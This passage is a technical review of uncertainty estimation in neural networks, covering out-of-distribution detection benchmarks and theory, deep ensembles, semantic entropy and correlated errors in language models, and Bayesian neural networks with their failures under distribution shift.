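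Glow transforms an image x into a vector z = f(x) and adds up two terms:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the density of z under a simple bell-shaped distribution, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or shrinks space near x. The first term was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, but the second was higher by enough to outweigh it. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version in which the second term is the same for every image, but it still assigned house numbers a higher density. For models of this restricted kind, they could explain the difference by the mean and variance of the images and the curvature of the model's density.

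A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates the role of variance. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But it is not a typical sequence, because about 10^28 sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100.

Density models of images have the same problem. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 values of an image as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest at the centre, where all values are zero, but almost all images drawn from the model lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away. Images whose values vary half as much lie about 28 units from the centre. Their density is about e^1,152 times that of a typical draw, although the model would almost never generate one.

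One possible response is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. Li and colleagues object that a typical input can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can give very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath rejected the explanation for the failure as implausible in 2021. They argued that tiny errors in the estimated density are enough to cause it.

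A perfect density estimate would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones come from a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The true density of the familiar inputs is the same at −2 and 2, so a detector based on it gives both the same score, even though an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. This detector's AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for one that flags the largest numbers. The better detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and a density fitted to familiar inputs contains no information about that.

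### How the ranking of detectors changes with the test

Detectors were difficult to compare for years because research groups used different test images, and some tuned their detectors on the same images they tested them on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules. It separated *near* cases, where new images resemble the training images, from *far* ones. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other small objects and the far ones show digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the researchers sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors, so the gap in difficulty between near and far partly results from the sorting.

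The table gives the AUROC for near and then far images. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Activation shaping (ASH), a 2023 method, removes most of the activity in a late layer of the network before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
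| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| Activation shaping | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.848 / 0.890 | not tested |

No method was best in every test. Activation shaping was the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour method beat plain softmax on CIFAR-10 but did worse than softmax on unfamiliar images that resembled ImageNet's. Rankings also depended on the network. Activation shaping lost much of its advantage on vision transformers, while a modified Mahalanobis score worked much better on them than on convolutional networks. The transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the convolutional network, but they were not clearly better at detection.

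Detection has improved faster for images far from the training data than for images near it. The best near result on ImageNet was a modest 0.822, which came from combining activation shaping with AugMix, a way of varying the training images.

In these tests, every familiar image came from the same source as the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which blurred images, drawings and newly collected photographs of the known classes counted as familiar. A good detector should accept these images because they still show classes the classifier was trained on. Most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near images, and plain softmax fell from 0.760 to 0.608. So many detectors flag images that the classifier may handle well.

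Pretraining on very large collections helped to some extent. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, was better than an ordinary ImageNet network at detecting both near and far images. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, was clearly better on far images but had mixed results on near ones. Zhang and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about CLIP too soon, because most of the detectors they had were incompatible with it.

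Text classifiers can do worse than image classifiers. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar. SNLI uses the same three answers, so accepting its pairs is not necessarily a mistake. The threshold also accepted more than 92% of the pairs from a third dataset, QNLI, which matches questions with sentences that may answer them.

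### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

Fang and colleagues, extending a conference paper of 2022, asked when a learning algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. They call detection *learnable* if the algorithm's expected error approaches the best error available to its set of possible rules as the number n of training examples grows. This must hold at a common rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. In symbols, with R_D(h) for the error of rule h in situation D and A(S) for the rule the algorithm learns from the sample S,

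E_S[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0.

Their first impossibility theorem says that detection is not learnable if every situation is possible. This holds for any set of rules that contains at least two that flag different inputs. The difficulty arises when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a tenth of the training photographs for a wildlife camera classifier might show empty forest, and the only new species it will meet might be so well camouflaged that it also looks like empty forest. If 1% of incoming photographs contain the new species, flagging every photograph that looks like empty forest misclassifies 9.9% of incoming photographs, and flagging none misclassifies 1%. If half contain it, the error rates are 5% and 50%. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the algorithm learns the same rule, which must be a bad one in at least one of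 them.

Fang and colleagues derive a condition that detection has to meet in order to be learnable. For every share α of unfamiliar inputs,

inf_h R^α(h) = (1 − α) · inf_h R^in(h) + α · inf_h R^out(h),

where R^in and R^out are the errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This means that no conflict may exist between doing well on the one and doing well on the other. In the camera example with α = ½, the right-hand side is zero, because never flagging is perfect on familiar photographs and always flagging is perfect on the new species. The left-hand side is 5%.

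Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps between the training examples, and each gap might hold ordinary variation or something new. For fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, Fang and colleagues proved that a large enough network can learn detection in all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that requirement, although a small colour photograph with 3,072 values can take about 10^7,398 forms. But when there is only one familiar class, the theory also requires the network to be able to represent nearly every way of dividing those forms into familiar and unfamiliar, which no network that could be built would do.

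Detection can be learned when some kinds of novelty are ruled out. Given a suitable set of candidate rules, it is learnable if unfamiliar inputs are always at least a minimum distance from familiar ones. Under further technical conditions, the nearest-neighbour method is then guaranteed to succeed with enough data. When there are only finitely many possible training distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if, for each training distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible error both on familiar inputs and on every kind of novelty that might accompany them. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones may overlap with them, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is learnable in such cases.

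The requirement in these theorems is strict because one rate of improvement has to hold for all situations at once. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax it to *non-uniform* learnability, which turns several of the negative results into positive ones. In learning theory, this relaxation generally lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case, so a user who cannot tell which case applies may not know whether the training data suffice.

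Experiments show a milder version of the same obstacle. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score by keeping only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one particular set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across their models. But the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes missing from ImageNet, made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

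### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues go further and argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers are misconceived. Logit scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, and feature scores measure how unusual its internal representation of the input is. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data.

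In one demonstration, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given dogs. Its training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem any feature-based detector could fix by training a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is somewhat too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, the example of the dogs and cats leaves little doubt that features can lack useful information.

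Logit scores can be misleading for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Some familiar ImageNet photographs show several objects, so uncertainty about the label is justified. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures produced as much confidence as familiar photographs, so the scores could not separate the two.

### Detecting mistakes instead of novelty

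Jaeger and colleagues point out that the standard tests for OOD detectors score them on finding novel inputs, even if the user wants to find errors. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a kind of ape that was missing from its training data. If the test counts the image as an outlier, the detector scores worse for not flagging it, even though the label is correct. By contrast, it scores better for not flagging a familiar kind of ape that the classifier mislabels.

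Jaeger and colleagues therefore evaluated detectors by the error rate among the answers left after filtering, averaged over all thresholds. This measure reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the filter's quality, and lower is better. The table compares their results for two scores on a vision transformer, converted to percentages.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
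|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| New varieties of known classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Distorted CIFAR-100 photographs | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| House numbers, including digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

Mahalanobis distance had been a leading method for detecting new classes, and it did best on the digits left out of training. Plain softmax did better when the correct class was still among the classifier's options. None of the methods that Jaeger and colleagues took from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. Specialised out-of-distribution detectors were ahead mainly on new classes very unlike the training classes, such as house numbers given to an object classifier.

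A rounding problem may have made softmax look worse in earlier studies. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of a vision transformer's answers. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.86 to 0.95.

An OOD detector can still be a useful second check alongside the model's confidence if the classifier is likely to receive images that belong to none of its classes.

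### When the likely shifts are known

Garov and Chaudhuri write that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, and Fang and colleagues prove positive theorems about it. Both suggest a defence of detectors, which is that a user rarely needs protection against every conceivable input. For example, a hospital can anticipate that its chest X-ray classifier will sometimes receive a knee or a sideways image, and can collect examples before anything goes wrong.

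Outlier exposure, which trains a detector on sample outliers, offers some evidence that a detector can flag unfamiliar inputs. In CIFAR-100 tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the AUROC on near images from 0.803 with plain softmax to 0.883. The sample outliers shared no classes with the test images but closely resembled one of the test sets. On far images, which looked quite different from the sample outliers, outlier exposure reached 0.814, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

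Li and colleagues found the same limit when they gave a classifier an extra class for "anything else". They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like the extra class's training examples.

Preparing for outliers can also make a classifier worse at its main task. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%, because training the network to be unsure about a wide variety of images also made it worse at recognising unusual versions of familiar ones. This might do a hospital more harm than good if it mainly expects images from new scanners. Li and colleagues note that developers of autonomous vehicles can be sure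 unfamiliar situations will occur, but the situations differ each time, so past examples may not resemble the next one.

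## What does disagreement among several models reveal?

The detectors in the previous section work best when developers know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Ensembles don't require this knowledge. Developers train several models for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The reasoning is that the training data largely determine the answer for a familiar input, so all the models should learn it. The data constrain the answers to unfamiliar inputs less, so the models may disagree on them.

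### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a simple recipe for ensembles of neural networks, now known as *deep ensembles*. Developers start M networks with different random weights, typically with M = 5. They train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time. For a new input x, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities,

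p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x).

The disagreement is the sum of the members' divergences from that average,

Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k).

Suppose all five networks give "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%. The average for "cat" is 60% and the disagreement is zero. If three networks are instead certain of "cat" and two are certain of "dog", the average is still 60%, but the disagreement is 3.37.

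An older way to make ensemble members differ is to train each on its own random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse, probably because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Random starting weights and shuffling made the networks differ enough without it. On ImageNet, one network mislabelled 22.2% of the images, an average of five mislabelled 19.1%, and an average of ten mislabelled 18.7%. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of networks, so most users stop at about five.

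The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. As they added networks, the average probabilities for letters spread more evenly across the digits, as they should when no digit is right. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Ensembles also did well in Snoek and Nado's later comparison on distorted images.

### Why different starting weights give different answers

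Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower the loss on the training examples, like walking downhill in a landscape with many valleys. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks with different starting weights end up in different valleys. The valleys are about equally deep, so the networks are about equally accurate, but they make different predictions.

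One study compared independently trained networks with substitutes that need less computation because they use several versions of a single network. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs received images of house numbers, the divergence was 0.384 among independently trained networks, 0.153 among snapshots from one training run, and 0.034 among copies of one trained network with independent random changes to each weight. The substitutes stay in one valley of the loss landscape, where predictions remain similar even if the weights differ considerably.

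Even the separately trained networks in Fort and colleagues' experiments disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were independent. For example, two networks that each label 90% of images correctly, with ten classes to choose from, would disagree on about 19% of images if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes.

### When all the models learn the same mistake

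The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, architecture and training method, so a misleading pattern in the data can mislead all of them. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients, and the machine prints a label in the corner of each image. Five networks with different starting weights all learn to treat the label as a sign of pneumonia. A new hospital uses portable machines for healthy patients too. When a healthy patient's image has the label, all five networks might put the probability of pneumonia between 94% and 96%, so they barely disagree even though the patient is healthy.

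Suppose the five networks classify 1,000 images from the new hospital as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and 100 of the images carry the misleading label. All five networks get those 100 wrong. On the other 900, each makes 100 errors, independently of the others. The table compares them with five networks that also make 200 errors each, but with no shared cause.

| | Some errors shared | All errors independent |
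|---|---|---|
| Errors by each network | 200 | 200 |
| Images on which all five agree | about 599 | about 328 |
| Errors among those images | about 100 | fewer than 1 |

A unanimous answer would almost certainly be right if the networks' errors were independent, but with the shared feature, one unanimous answer in six is wrong, hardly better than the one in five for a single network. A doctor can't tell from the ensemble's output which situation applies.

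An identity in Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, explains what disagreement does measure. If disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes, then for any input

ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − disagreement.

For example, suppose one network gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 50%, with "dog" as the only alternative. Their disagreement is 0.08. Averaging their predictions improves the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.18 if the animal is a cat, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it is a dog. The disagreement is the same in both cases because it measures how much averaging helps, not how much error remains.

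### Can one larger network do the same?

A larger network also improves on a smaller one, so Abe and colleagues tested whether an ensemble offers anything that a single network of equal accuracy does not. An ensemble of four small networks and one wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder collection of the same kinds of photographs. The two methods also helped on mostly the same images. Their per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

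They then tested the idea that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images because the training data constrain them less. Members did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but the difference almost disappeared between familiar and unfamiliar images on which single networks were equally unsure. The overall difference arose mostly because the unfamiliar collections contained more images that made single networks unsure. In these tests, disagreement therefore added little warning of unfamiliarity beyond the uncertainty of the individual networks.

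This can be consistent with Snoek and Nado's finding that doubling a network's filters did not match an ensemble under strong distortion. Abe and colleagues compared models of matched performance, and a network with twice the filters may still be less accurate than an ensemble. They acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult, and still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions. All their unfamiliar images belonged to known classes, so they did not test whether disagreement is more useful for images from new classes.

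### Why disagreement can shrink as models grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks disagreed less, even though a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, each with two hidden layers, and varied the number of units and training examples. On handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak. Single networks with dropout gave a similar result.

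Disagreement among networks was sometimes a misleading sign of unfamiliar inputs. When large networks were trained on little CIFAR-10 data, they disagreed less on images of house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell below 0.5, worse than chance. It also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on plenty of data, which the researchers could not explain. Large networks trained on plenty of data detected house numbers well, so large size alone does not make disagreement useless.

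One possible explanation is that a large network already acts as an ensemble. Suppose its output is the average of the predictions of many internal subnetworks, which vary independently by about 20 percentage points. Averaging four of them reduces the variation to 10 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 2. An ensemble of networks that each average 100 subnetworks would therefore show almost no disagreement, even though the subnetworks still disagree as much as before. Whether real networks work this way remains a hypothesis.

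*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust disagreement. If the training objective determines a single best predictor, longer training brings every member of the ensemble closer to it, and disagreement goes to zero however much remains unknown. If several predictors satisfy the objective equally well, disagreement reflects the random starting weights. In an example where the correct uncertainty is known, disagreement is (α/τ)² times that value, where α is the scale of the starting weights and τ is the spread of predictors considered plausible before training. Doubling α therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty, even though knowledge of the task hasn't changed. Practical ensembles lie between these extremes.

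Results on language models are more encouraging. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how well models predict the next piece of text. They split a model's average loss, above the minimum that the text's own unpredictability imposes, into two parts:

(members' average loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − minimum).

The avoidable loss consists of disagreement among the models and the error that remains after averaging their predictions, which includes everything they get wrong together. In one model family trained on web text, a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%, according to fitted curves. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable loss as models grow. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers had to estimate the minimum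 possible loss. It is also an average over ordinary text, so a user cannot tell from it whether the models share a particular false belief.

Training a large language model five times to build an ensemble is expensive. It is cheaper to train one model partway and then continue training several copies of it, each with a different ordering of the data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the more training the copies shared, the less they disagreed, which fits what Fort and colleagues had seen in image networks.

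### Asking one language model many times

Sampling several answers from a single language model takes even less computation. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. Simply comparing their wording would be misleading, since "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers, instead measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

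*HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps. A user samples K answers to the same question, and a second language model sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. If six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean Sydney, the entropy is zero. A threshold on entropy could flag the first set, even though its most common answer is right, and would accept the second, even though every answer is wrong.

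Low semantic entropy shows only that a model is consistent, although *HalluScan* treats it as a sign of factual grounding. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the model's answers and their entropy would stay the same. The method's main target is also narrower than factual error in general. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes it as a highly competitive indicator of confabulation, where a model makes something up. It can miss a misconception learned from the training data, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

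Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by using a linear classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the language model's internal activity. However, even a perfect estimate would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

### Different language models often make the same error

Comparing models from different companies might catch errors that one model repeats. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how independent such models are, using results for 349 models in one collection of benchmarks and 71 in another. For each pair, it measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta unsurprisingly agreed on 97% of their shared errors. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection,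 agreed on 99.87% of theirs. The errors shared by those two models covered about 22% of all questions.

More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. A user who checks a strong model with the strongest other model available may therefore choose one that is likely to share its mistakes.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most popular wrong option. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100% across the questions. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong.

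*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

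At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. This figure overstates their combined knowledge, because one of 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question may be right by luck. A user who doesn't already know the answer also can't tell which model to believe.

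## Do Bayesian neural networks give usable uncertainty about what they have not learned?

An ensemble contains only the handful of networks its developers trained. A *Bayesian neural network* instead averages the predictions from every possible setting of its weights, giving each setting as much influence as the data justify. If the data don't settle what to predict for an input, settings that make different predictions should all keep some influence, and the averaged prediction should be uncertain.

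The developer starts with a *prior* p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before any data. It is usually a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the distribution after the training examples D = (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n):

p(w|D) ∝ p(w) · p(y₁|x₁, w) · … · p(y_n|x_n, w).

The prediction for a new input x is the average over the posterior,

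p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

Suppose a network's weights had only two possible settings, A and B, which were equally probable before training. On each of three training images, A assigns a probability of 90% to the right label and B assigns 60%. Multiplying across the images gives 0.729 for A and 0.216 for B, so A gets 77% of the posterior probability and B gets 23%. If A then assigns 95% to "cat" on a new image and B assigns 30%, the prediction for "cat" is the average weighted by those posterior probabilities, which is 80%.

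Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for a real network. No formula solves the integral, and trying just ten values for each of 1,000 weights would mean checking 10^1,000 combinations. Modern networks have far more than 1,000 weights, so researchers approximate the posterior instead.

### Four approximations

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws sample networks from the posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle and simulates how the particle would slide over a surface on which more probable weights lie lower. It then either accepts the new weights or keeps the old ones, using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. The samples follow the true posterior given unlimited time, but each slide can take tens of thousands of steps, and every step uses the whole training set.

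*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), often a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts q to maximise

average of log p(D|w) over q − KL(q ‖ p),

where the first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior. This is the method that Snoek and Nado struggled to make work on larger datasets.

The *Laplace approximation* takes a network trained in the ordinary way and fits a Gaussian around its weights, without retraining. The Gaussian is narrower where the training loss, including a term for the prior, curves more sharply. In the simplest case, a weight with a curvature of 100 gets a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with a curvature of 1 gets a standard deviation of 1.

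Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that ordinary dropout training can be read as approximate Bayesian inference. To estimate uncertainty, the user leaves dropout on at prediction time and measures how much the outputs vary over many runs. They presented this as a way to get uncertainty from existing models without reducing accuracy or increasing computational complexity, although the repeated runs multiply the computation needed for each prediction.

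### A ceiling on confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues had proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input grows. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that, with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights can stop this, even if it covers only the last layer. Let φ be the features that reach the last layer, and let that layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit gap then has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging over the weights gives roughly the same confidence as a single network with the gap

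z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

As the input grows, the top and bottom of this fraction eventually grow at the same rate, so z levels off. For a logit gap with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, an ordinary network would give 88% confidence and the Bayesian one gives 84%. Multiplying the input by ten, with no unit switching and no constant terms, raises the mean to 20 and the standard deviation to 10. The ordinary network is then almost certain, but the Bayesian one gives about 96%, however much larger the input becomes. Temperature scaling cannot do this because its divisor does not grow with the input. The sign of z does not change, so the network's answers stay the same.

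The theorem guarantees a ceiling on confidence but does not guarantee that confidence will fall. In the example, it still rises from 84% to 96%. The ceiling depends on Σ, which depends on the prior. A wider prior lowers the ceiling, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. If the standard deviation in the example were 4 instead of 1, confidence would be 69% on the very large input but only 68% on the original one. For more than two classes, the paper reports supporting experiments but no proof.

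### What near-exact posteriors predict

A Bayesian network may perform badly because of the approximation of its posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed most of that doubt by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 of Google's specialised chips. Drawing 720 sample networks for CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, whereas a normal training run makes a few hundred.

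They checked the samples by comparing runs with different starting points. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, a single run covered nearly the same range as all the runs together. Some individual weights differed greatly between runs, so the sampling was not perfect, but the predictions were probably close to those of the true posterior.

On familiar data from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and film reviews, the HMC networks were more accurate than deep ensembles of 50 networks and about as well calibrated. The ensembles' predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were, which suggests that a deep ensemble is a reasonable rough Bayesian method.

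Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) detected unfamiliar images better than an ensemble did, but the gain was small for the compute it required. When confidence was used to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones, the AUROC was 0.857 with HMC and 0.853 with the ensemble. For telling CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, it was 0.881 and 0.853. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached 0.882 and 0.991 on the two tasks with a tiny fraction of the compute.

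On distorted photographs, HMC was the worst of the methods compared, in both accuracy and the probability it gave the right label. Under the strongest distortions, even a single ordinary network did better. The Bayesian average was more than 5 points more accurate than an ordinary network on undistorted photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%.

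### How a black pixel can spoil the average

A follow-up study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explained the failure. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which means that their value is zero. The network multiplies a corner pixel by its weight, so on every training image the product is zero whatever the weight is. The weight has no effect on the probability of the training labels, and in Bayes' rule those probabilities are the only route by which data can change the prior. The posterior for this weight w_k is therefore the same as its prior:

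p(w_k|D) = p(w_k).

This does no harm while the corners stay black. But suppose fog or a camera fault raises 100 such pixels to a brightness of 0.5, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 1. A first-layer unit whose sum was 2 now computes 2 plus a random number, different for each sampled network, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 × √100 = 5. Averaging over many networks does not cancel this noise, because a ReLU sets only the negative sums to zero. The unit's average output rises from 2 to about 3.2, and the later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

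Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights. If a corner pixel is dark in every training image, the weights attached to it don't affect the network's predictions during training, so only the penalty acts on them and pushes them to zero. The trained network then ignores that pixel if it lights up in a new image. Deep ensembles and dropout build on networks trained this way, which helps explain why they cope better with distorted images than a far more exact Bayesian average.

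The problem extends beyond pixels that are always black. If two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. Noise that makes the two pixels differ then brings this uncertainty into the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues proved a similar result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs, and for convolutional networks if the relation holds within every small patch of the image. Noise breaks such relations, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them, which fits the finding that Bayesian networks did best on rotated and shifted digits. On foggy digits, a convolutional Bayesian network with one choice of prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

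They also proposed a prior that gives the first-layer weights little spread in directions along which the training images do not vary. This prior made Bayesian networks roughly competitive with ensembles, though the Bayesian networks still did worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast. The experiments used only small models because HMC requires so much computation.

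The posterior in this example correctly reflected the lack of information about lit corners in the data. The problem was the prior, under which a grey corner was as likely to matter as a stroke in the middle of the image. A person who knows what digits are would not make that assumption.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had already found trouble on familiar data. They raised the posterior to a power that depends on a temperature T,

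p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T).

This temperature changes how much influence each setting of the weights has, unlike temperature scaling, which changes one network's probabilities. At T = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. A *cold* posterior, with T below 1, concentrates on the best-scoring weights, as if each training example had occurred 1/T times. In the earlier two-setting example, A's share rises from 77% at T = 1 to 92% at T = 0.5, and to more than 99.999% at T = 0.1.

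Wenzel and colleagues found that a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 predicted better with a "cold" posterior, one whose temperature T is below 1, which amounts to counting the same evidence more than once. Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score all improved when T was well below 1, and at T = 1 the Bayesian average did worse than one ordinary network. Results were similar for film reviews, with the best temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. If the prior and the model were sound, overcounting the evidence should have made predictions worse. Earlier papers had often used cold posteriors without making much of it, in one case because of a programming mistake. The finding also cast doubt on the search for better approximations, since approximating a poor posterior more accurately does not fix the posterior itself.

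Wenzel and colleagues could not determine the cause. They tested their sampling method on small artificial problems built so that T = 1 had to be best, and it was, which makes faulty sampling a less likely explanation. The prior looked more suspect, because untrained networks drawn from it put nearly all images into the same few classes. But widening or narrowing the prior did not remove the effect.

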